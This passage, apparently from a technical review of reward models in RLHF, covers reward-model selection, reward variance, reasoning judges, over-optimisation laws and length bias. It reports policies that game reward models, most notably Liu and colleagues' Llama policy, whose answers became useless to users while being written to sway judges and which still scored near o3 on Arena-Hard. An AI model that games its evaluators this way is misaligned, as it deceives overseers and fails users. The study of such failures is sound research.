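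If the three deliberately poor reward models are excluded, the test scores of the other 14 correlate at about +0.7 with the best-of-16 results and about −0.7 with the PPO results. The PPO correlation is negative because the mismatched reward models happened to score highest. Still, using the top-scoring reward model for PPO would have been close to the worst choice available. Checking RM-Bench, PPE and the first RewardBench would not have helped, because the Llama-based reward models also did well on those.

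It is not clear why matching matters so much. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training, so this was a small mismatch. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank the answers of their own starting model somewhat higher than other reward models do, which may be related.

Other experiments show that a reward model can improve a policy from a different model family. Amazon's Rufus-Air, a GLM model, gained 14 points on Arena-Hard's creative prompts from a reward model built on Qwen3, and InternLM2-7B-Reward improved Frick and colleagues' Llama policy by 26 rating points. Li, Fu and Guo's Llama-based reward model helped a Llama policy far more than a Qwen policy, but the Qwen policy started from a higher win rate, so the mismatch may not explain the difference.

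Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading it. Developers would train a new reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same model the policy started from. This is practical for an 8-billion-parameter policy, but a very large policy would require training and running a very large reward model.

### Why equally accurate reward models can train different policies

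Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied this question in a synthetic setting, with a known reward function as the ground truth. Accuracy correlated positively but weakly with policy quality, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on how the researchers measured accuracy.

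One reason test accuracy can fail to predict win rate is that it doesn't show whether a reward model's mistakes have something in common. Suppose two reward models each pick the better cover letter in 90% of test pairs. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other makes all of them by scoring letters that flatter the employer too high. In training, the random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but the consistent ones teach the policy to flatter. As the policy's letters become more flattering, the second reward model misjudges a growing share of them, and its accuracy on the policy's answers drops well below 90%.

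Razin and colleagues describe another reason, which applies even to a reward model that makes no mistakes. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas many training algorithms also respond to the distances between them. Their measure of those distances is the *reward variance* for a prompt x, taken over answers that the policy itself writes:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

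Here r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. The variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn at random. It is high if the reward model gives clearly different scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

Two hypothetical reward models rank five cover letters, A to E, in the same, correct order. The policy writes letters A to D equally often and almost never writes E, which is excellent.

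| Letter | Chance that the policy writes it | Score from reward model 1 | Score from reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | one in a million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 25% | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| B | 25% | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| C | 25% | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| D | 25% | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Both reward models have perfect accuracy and use the same scale from 0 to 1. But the variance is 0.05 for reward model 1 and about 0.000125 for reward model 2, which is 400 times smaller. The variance is smaller because nearly all of reward model 2's scale is taken up by the gap between the other letters and a higher-scoring letter that the policy never writes.

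In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the push towards an answer is its probability times its score's distance from the average. For letter A, this is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 with reward model 1 and 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.00375 with reward model 2. The second push is in the right direction but 20 times weaker, so the policy hardly moves.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how long training takes. If V is the starting policy's average reward variance over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

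$$t \;\geq\; c \cdot V^{-1/3}$$

where c depends on the amount of improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the policy's architecture. A variance 400 times smaller makes this minimum about 7 times as long. The bound applies whether one measures improvement by the reward model's score or by the true reward. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training only approximates.

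They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every pair wrong is fast if it scores one excellent answer far above the rest. Because reward variance depends on what the policy tends to write, the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. This may partly explain why test accuracy predicts the results of selection better than those of training.

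### Evidence that spread matters

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO. They trained five reward models on the preferences of ArmoRM, the gold judge, and varied the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. They also built an artificial reward model that ranks answers exactly as ArmoRM does but shrinks the scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts. Before measuring the variance, they put all the reward models on a common overall scale.

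| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, little spread | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| The gold judge itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model, whose scores had little spread, improved the policy much more slowly than the imperfect ones. For roughly the first full pass through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the gold judge's own scores. In longer runs, however, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, as the policy began to exploit their errors.

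After half a pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. However, the experiment included an artificial reward model with perfect accuracy and tiny variance, which shifts these figures strongly in the theory's favour. In three variations of the experiment, which used a smaller policy, different fine-tuning data and another gold judge, the correlation for variance alone was only 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39 respectively. The correlation for the average was 0.89 and 0.73 in two of the three, but only 0.29 in the one where the reward models had similar variances to begin with.

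The table also shows that a public test set can be misleading. Of the trained reward models, the one trained without any of the policy's answers was the most accurate on UltraFeedback's answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. In the experiments, reward models of this kind worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause over-optimisation.

### GRPO removes much of the effect

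GRPO rescales the scores within each group. For a group consisting of letters A to D, both reward models therefore give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the 400-fold difference in variance disappears. Many developers now train with GRPO, so it matters whether the experiments support the theory for GRPO too.

Razin and colleagues did not repeat the main experiment with GRPO. They used it only to check whether the best reward model depends on the policy. Four public reward models each trained three small policies, and the figures show the gain in gold reward, averaged over three runs:

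| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned by the researchers | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.131 | 0.290 | 0.150 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.067 | 0.281 | 0.159 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.101 | 0.274 | 0.139 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.080 | 0.279 | 0.140 |

The best reward model changes from policy to policy, although the four results for the fine-tuned Llama are too close to separate. Variance doesn't explain the pattern. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance for every policy, yet training with it gave the best result for two policies and the second best for the third. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance every time and never gave the best result. The scores it gave rose the most during training, but it is also less accurate, and a reward model with widely spread scores will show a larger rise for the same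 change in the answers.

RewardBench scores predicted the gains no better. With RLOO, the fine-tuned Llama gained 0.320 from the reward model that scored 74.5 and 0.278 from the one that scored 90.9. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct instead gained more from the higher-scoring reward model, 0.124 against 0.097.

Spread can still matter under GRPO in two ways. If a reward model gives every letter in a group the same score, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is a real risk with judges that grade in whole numbers. If the true differences are tiny, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the noise along with them. For example, if reward model 2's scores shift by 0.01 whenever a letter uses a different greeting, the greeting will affect GRPO's advantages as much as the step from letter B to letter A. The original argument applies more directly to PPO, RLOO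 or a version of GRPO without the division, such as the one used in part of Rufus-Air's training.

### Reasoning judges that were more accurate and trained worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov ran a larger comparison in creative writing. They first trained Qwen3-32B to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It was right on 79% of new pairs, and they used it as the gold judge. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its judgments. At each size, one judge answered immediately and another reasoned first.

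The developer trained a separate policy with each judge, using *online DPO*. The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks the better one, and DPO updates the policy before it writes the next pair. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the developer discards the pair if the two verdicts favor different stories. Unlike in Frick and colleagues' experiment, the judge therefore compares stories from a policy that has already adapted to its preferences.

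On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But when the gold judge compared the trained policies, those trained by answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight settings. The differences here are on the same scale as Arena ratings:

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy | 95% interval |
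|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The interval excludes zero in five of the eight. The intervals account only for chance in the comparisons, not for variation across repeated training runs.

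The same pattern appears between checkpoints of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its training. Its accuracy was 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better.

The policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for the other policies. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the gold judge's rating of the policy fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the training judge's rating kept rising. By the end, the policy was slightly behind one trained with an untrained reasoning judge.

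As a possible explanation, the researchers look at what a wrong label does in DPO. If m is the margin in the DPO loss, a correct label gives a loss of −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function. Swapping the labels gives

$$-\log \sigma(-m) = -\log \sigma(m) + m$$

so each mistake adds m to the loss and pushes the policy to make the better story less likely relative to the worse one. How much harm this does depends on the pair. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore send the policy in different directions, especially once it writes stories unlike those in the test. Raychev and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

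These results don't establish that reasoning makes a judge worse for training policies. The answer-only judges were trained by ordinary fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by GRPO, so the difference in results may come from the training method. The gold judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, and may share preferences with the answer-only judges that imitate it. Earlier, in March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues found that policies learned to exploit judges that answer without reasoning, which is evidence against the conclusion that reasoning makes judges worse.

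Raychev and colleagues therefore had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best policies in two of the settings. It rated the answer-only judge's policy better in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%), so either policy could be better. The gold judge's ratings imply that the answer-only judge's policy would win about 69% and 82% of comparisons in those settings, so Qwen3-235B's ratings show a much smaller advantage, if any.

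The win rate also doesn't measure repetition across stories. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. The gold judge can't detect this because it compares only two stories at a time, but a person who asked for three stories would notice immediately.

The judge's size predicted the trained policy's rating more reliably than its format did. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge trained a much better-rated policy than a 4-billion-parameter one, so using a judge larger than the policy can help. Across the 16 runs, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a rating increase of roughly 115 to 135 points. However, all of these ratings come from the same gold judge, and Frick and colleagues' results for Nemotron and InternLM2 show that size doesn't help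 when the reward models differ in other ways.

### Whether a judge's reasons predict more than its verdicts

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring whether a generative reward model reaches correct verdicts for the right reasons. RRM-32B, which was trained specifically as a reward model, and the general-purpose Qwen3-14B score less than one point apart on offline tests with pairs from HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE. Lai and colleagues used each of them to train a Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, while the one trained with RRM-32B got sharply worse.

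The judges' written reasons were very different. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and one answer is kind while the other is a lecture about the amygdala. A judge can prefer the kind answer because it has bullet points. That verdict is right, but a policy trained on such verdicts learns to write bullet points.

To measure this, Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled a reference explanation for each pair and then checked whether the judge's reasons covered its main points. *Spurious correctness* is the share of right verdicts whose reasons fail that check. The *fidelity score* is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right:

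$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B has an accuracy of 74.7% and a spurious correctness of 59.0%, so its fidelity is 0.747 × 0.41, or 30.6%.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained further on verdicts alone | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
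| Qwen3-14B, trained further on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

Training Qwen3-14B as a judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy slightly but made its reasons worse, so an offline test that records only verdicts would show an improvement. Lai and colleagues' method, which rewards the judge only if both the verdict and the reasons pass, improved both accuracy and reasons. They report that judges trained this way also produced better policies.

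They conclude that fidelity predicts the outcome of training beyond what accuracy can. The comparison of RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B fits that claim but is weak evidence for it, because the two judges come from different developers and differ in many ways. RRM-32B is twice as large, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, a match that may itself have helped if Malik and colleagues are right. The outcome was again an average over graded tasks, not a win rate.

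Spurious correctness also partly measures agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and marked the results. A judge that cited a real flaw absent from the reference reasons would lose points. Gemini 3 Pro itself has the lowest spurious correctness on all three test sets. On PPE its rate is only 1.6%, even though it predicts fewer of the votes than Gemini 2.5 Pro does (62.7% against 69.8%).

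Training judges on reasons has also had mixed results. In EnGRICH's comparison, a policy trained with a judge rewarded for consistency with human reasons scored no higher on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard than a policy trained with a judge that learned from verdicts alone. A policy trained with EnGRICH's own version of the idea scored somewhat higher. Fidelity can't be measured for scalar reward models or for answer-only judges like Raychev and colleagues', because they give no reasons.

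### What to measure before a training run

An offline score is good enough to rule out bad reward models, which in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs were those scoring below roughly 45 on RewardBench 2. To choose among the rest, the developer needs to look at how each one scores responses from the policy it would train.

The most useful measurement is accuracy on the policy's own answers. The developer samples pairs of answers from the policy to a few hundred prompts like those in the planned run, has people or an unrelated gold judge pick the better one, and counts how often each reward model agrees. The margin of error is about 5 points with 400 pairs and about 3 with 1,000. The trained reward models in Razin and colleagues' main experiment differed by only 7 points on this measure, so a very small sample won't separate good candidates. It helps to break the result down by prompt type and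 look at the weakest type before the average.

The developer can use the same answers to check whether the scores have enough spread. If training will use GRPO, the developer can count the groups in which all the scores are tied, and check whether rewording an answer without changing its content moves its score as much as a real improvement does. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it also makes sense to put the candidate reward models' scores on a common scale and compare their variance, though high variance helps only if the reward model is also accurate. For a generative reward model, the developer can read 50 of its explanations for correct verdicts to see whether they discuss the content or the bullet points, which doesn't require a second model to grade them.

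When two reward models are otherwise equal, the one trained from the same starting model as the policy is the safer choice. If the best candidate was trained from a different model, the developer can train a new reward model from the policy's starting model on the same data, or at least trust the candidate's test accuracy less.

None of these checks has been shown to predict win rates across many policies, so the last step is a short trial run with the two or three best candidates. The developer trains a policy against each for perhaps 100 steps and has an unrelated judge compare the resulting policies with each other and with the untrained one. On 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is just enough to detect a difference as large as that between the best and worst of Frick and colleagues' nine policies, but not enough to rank the seven in between.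 A short trial will also miss a collapse like the one in Raychev and colleagues' run, which began only after step 320, so the comparisons have to continue during the full run.

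## Checking whether a higher score means better answers

In Raychev and colleagues' collapsing run, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 while the gold judge's rating fell. A developer can detect such over-optimisation only with a measure that the policy isn't training on.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small reward model, using best-of-N or PPO. As optimisation continued, the small reward model's score kept rising, but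 the gold score peaked and then fell.

Two formulas fit the gold score's gain over the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-N gains 0.75 at d = 1, 1 at d = 2, 0.75 at d = 3 and nothing at d = 4. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which in this example means a KL divergence of 4 nats, or choosing from about 150 answers. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

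The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The RL formula also fits training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods like DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

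The two constants roughly correspond to two kinds of error. Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores makes real quality rise more slowly, which lowers α, but never makes it fall. β captures the fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep adding points for length after extra length has stopped helping.

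Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell later and less. Reward models of any size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher level and so gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

These curves come from policies that were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might fail for stronger policies.

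### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, answers have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and the policy knows about quality only from M comparisons. If K is the KL divergence allowed, the average gain is at most

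$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the current prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those, so the limit grows with their number in the same way as the highest of N scores does in best-of-N.

Extra data raises the limit on useful KL divergence slowly because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raises the limit by at most 0.69 nats, and doubling N in best-of-N increases the KL divergence by about the same amount.

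To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold judge label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these pairs and used them to select from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, the peak gold score closely followed √log M (R² = 0.992), where M is the number of labeled pairs, but log M fitted almost as well (0.990). The fits for √M (0.803) and M (0.571) were much worse. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but the returns from more data clearly diminish fast. The researchers did not test human preferences or actual policy training.

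Comparisons of the current policy's answers may help more than extra comparisons of the original kind. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times during policy training, each time on the current policy's answers, raises the final gold score by βd log k. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

### Why a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem

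A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but in Gao and colleagues' runs it protected the gold score no better than ending the run early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty.

In their March 2026 study, Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter judge that answered without reasoning, and the policy over-optimised at every weight. Raychev and colleagues varied DPO's β between 0.002 and 0.1, and the weakest setting reached by far the highest gold rating, 1122 against 357 for the strongest. Over those fairly short runs, a strong penalty mostly prevented improvement. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether the change leads to better cover letters or to ones that exploit the reward model.

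### How a small bias grows

Policies most often exploit length and formatting, because adding a bulleted list is easier than improving an argument. The bias toward these features starts in the preference data. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2024) found that the answers Arena's voters preferred averaged 192 words, against 160 for the ones they rejected. On AlpacaEval, the answers GPT-4 preferred averaged 325 words, against 239 for the ones it rejected.

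The researchers also removed a particular kind of formatting from answers without changing the content. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, and ArmoRM preferred it in 98%.

Very little data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with bold text or lists from a set of about 72,000 preference pairs, then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won:

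| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row corresponds to about 500 pairs. Each column comes from separate reward models, trained with pairs for that format only.

Training then magnifies the reward model's preferences, even slight ones, because the optimal policy scales each answer's probability by e^(r/β), where β is again the penalty's weight. Suppose a reward model gives bold text an extra 0.3 points, so it prefers the bold version of a letter with a probability of 57%. If β is 0.1, the odds of bold text rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. A policy that used bold in 30% of its letters would then use it in about 90%.

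When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, all four of their reward models, including the one trained without any added pairs, made the policy use more bold text and lists. That reward model had almost no preference for lists themselves, so the policy may have learned to use them along with something else the reward model favored, such as thoroughness.

### Length penalties and debiased reward models

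The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token. Suppose letter A scores 0.8 and has 600 tokens, while letter B scores 0.2 and has 100. With a penalty of 0.0015 per token, A ends up at −0.1 and B at 0.05, so training favours the bad letter because it is short. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that subtracting a penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. They multiply the reward by a length factor instead:

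$$\hat r_i = r_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here ℓ_i is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group, and α sets the strength. With α = 1 and an average of 350 tokens, A gets 0.29 and B gets 0.16, so the better letter still scores higher. An answer with a reward of 0 gains nothing by being short.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 41.0 and used an average of 12,885 tokens. Training with the multiplied reward gave a score of 44.0 with an average of 8,760 tokens, while a hard limit of about 4,000 tokens lowered the score to 32.5. Li and colleagues report that the multiplied reward also shortened answers in chat training while keeping GRPO's gains.

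The method needs non-negative rewards, but a scalar reward model's raw scores are often negative. If both letters scored −1, the long one would get −0.37 and the short one −0.78, so the formula would reward padding. A developer has to convert the scores first, for example into win rates between 0 and 1.

A length penalty also has to cover the part of the output that is growing, which may be the reasoning rather than the final answer. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a policy whose outputs grew rapidly during training on a generative reward model, mostly in the reasoning before the answer. The reward model scored only the final answer, so it could not have rewarded the extra reasoning directly. NVIDIA added a bonus for outputs shorter than others in the same group and a matching penalty for longer ones. It gave further bonuses for brevity only to high-quality answers.

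The alternative is to remove the bias from the reward model, which has worked only partly. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compares several debiasing methods on Skywork's preference data. The best one still left a correlation of 0.468 between score and length. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), three reward models had correlations of 0.27 to 0.37. A correction meant to reduce the correlation made no clear difference for two of them and raised the third from 0.37 to 0.44. The right target isn't zero, because a longer answer can be better. Srivastava and colleagues' artificial training pairs, which target misleading features in general, raised RewardBench accuracy by up to 5.4 points. This offline result doesn't show whether a policy would stop padding its answers.

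Correcting a length bias can also go too far. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a reward for reasoning tasks that favoured short answers. Without correction, the policy exploited this bias and its answers became 35% shorter. Two partial corrections changed answer length by −4% and +13%. The full correction introduced a bias towards long answers, which the policy exploited by writing answers 34% longer. The length of the policy's own answers during training is therefore a better guide than the reward model's correlation on a fixed test set.

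### Reasoning judges and answers written to sway the judge

Length control and style control can reveal padding and heavy formatting. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues described a failure that neither can reveal.

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, and the training judges were the small Qwen3 models that had learned to imitate its scores, with or without reasoning first. Each training judge was used to train three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, and the gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts during training.

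Most policies trained on answer-only judges eventually got the highest possible score from their own judge, but their gold scores rose and then fell sharply, as in the 2022 results. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Giving that judge a rubric written by the gold judge didn't help either.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score also kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. These runs were a success by the usual test, in which an independent, stronger judge confirms the gain.

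The researchers then checked more than 100 of the Llama policy's answers and found that they had become useless to the user and were consistently written to sway the judge. The gold judge's instructions already told it to give very low marks to answers crafted to earn a high score, but it failed to recognise the pattern, even when the researchers tried several stronger warnings.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard v2.0, which uses different prompts, compares answers in pairs and, in this test, had GPT-4.1 as its judge. The table includes a second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, which had learned to sway judges in a similar way:

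| Model | Creative writing, style-controlled | Creative writing, raw | Hard prompts, style-controlled | Hard prompts, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 85.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 85.9% | 48.5% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 88.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |

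In creative writing, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 came within 3 points of o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models of 2025. The pairwise policy also came within a point of o3 on hard prompts. Style control raised the pointwise policy's scores slightly and lowered the pairwise policy's scores, which remained close to o3's.

The result has limits. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, possibly because the two models behaved differently before training. The experiment shows that the trick carries over to another judge, but the gold judge and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so it doesn't show that the trick would work on another company's judge. Arena-Hard's other default judge, Gemini 2.5, would have been a useful comparison.

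The results depended heavily on how the reasoning judge was trained. The successful judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning. Judges that skipped the imitation step led to ordinary over-optimisation, with falling gold scores. Skipping it lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge only from 85.9 to 85.1, so an offline test would hardly have separated the two versions. Judges that wrote shorter reasoning also trained worse policies. One explanation is that a judge that closely imitates the gold judge's reasoning also has the same weaknesses, so a policy that finds them during training can exploit the gold judge as well.

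### Why the October 2026 study reached the opposite result

Raychev and colleagues found that answer-only judges trained better policies than reasoning judges in seven of eight settings. The two studies differ in almost everything that could matter:

| | Liu and colleagues, March 2026 | Raychev and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons first | Qwen3-32B trained on Reddit votes, which answers at once |
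| Training of the reasoning judges | Imitating the gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO on verdicts only |
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
| Judge's output | Mostly a score for one answer | The better of two stories |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Judges that led to higher gold scores | Reasoning | Answer-only |

How the reasoning judges were trained explains part of the conflict. Raychev and colleagues' judges learned from verdicts alone, and when Liu and colleagues trained judges that way, their policies over-optimised too. Part of the cause may be that judges can reach right verdicts through flawed reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the rate of this reached 44% for one 7-billion-parameter reward model. Raychev and colleagues could not have trained their judges to copy their gold judge's reasoning, because it doesn't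 write any. They did train a judge to copy the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B, but it was right only 64.7% of the time, against 83.2% for the one trained with GRPO.

In both studies, the better kind of judge was also the kind that resembled the gold judge. Training on a similar judge may raise the gold judge's scores whether or not the answers improve. Neither study tested this by repeating the whole experiment with a different gold judge.

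Run length may also matter. Liu and colleagues' policies took at least 700 steps to learn their trick, and Raychev and colleagues' main results stop at about 460 steps. The comparison is rough because the steps aren't the same size.

Neither study gives developers good reason to expect that using one kind of judge will lead to better answers for users. Liu and colleagues' best scores came from useless answers, and Raychev and colleagues did not have anyone rate the stories.

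### Loss of variety

A policy can also write good answers that are all alike. For example, Raychev and colleagues' answer-only policy opened 94% of its stories with the same line. It also repeated more lines than the policy trained on the reasoning judge, though both had converged on a style.

The training objective encourages the policy to favor phrasings that the reward model scores slightly higher, even when they are no better. If two openings are equally good but the reward model scores one 0.05 points higher, training to the optimum with a KL coefficient β of 0.02 multiplies the odds of using it over the other by e^2.5, or about 12. Only the KL penalty limits this shift, and developers often set β close to zero.

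A win rate scores each answer separately, so it can't show that a model's answers repeat each other. A hundred cover letters could each win their own comparison even if they all had the same opening, which an employer who received them all would notice.

To measure variety, a developer can have the starting policy and the trained policy each answer 100 prompts five times, with the same sampling settings. Counting repeated first sentences, within and across prompts, would have caught this case.

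### A checklist for a higher win rate

Each of these checks can reveal a failure that the others may miss:

| Check | Failure it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A judge from another model family | A gain that depends on one judge's preferences | Tricks and biases that work on most judges |
| People reading samples | Answers that win without helping the user | Rare failures, and errors the reader can't recognise |
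| Length, formatting and refusal rates | Padding, decoration and needless refusals | Changes in content |
| Tasks with checkable answers | Lost accuracy or ability to follow instructions | Worse writing or advice |
| Earlier checkpoints | A policy that has passed its peak | A trick that also fools the judge making the comparison |
| Several answers to each prompt | Loss of variety | Answers that are varied but bad |

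The second judge should come from a different developer than the reward model, the benchmark judge and any model that labelled the training data. Although Raychev and colleagues' second judge belonged to the same family as the first, even it found a much smaller advantage than the gold ratings implied. If a gain shrinks this much with a new judge, the chat model's developer should not report the original win rate alone.

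Reading samples takes an hour or two, and it exposed the problem with Liu and colleagues' policy. If a failure affects 5% of answers, a reader who looks at 50 random ones has a 92% chance of seeing at least one case. The check works best when the reader sees the old and new policies' answers side by side without labels, and also reads the answers with the highest rewards, since these are likely to include exploits. A small model suddenly matching a much stronger one is a reason to read the answers before trusting the score.

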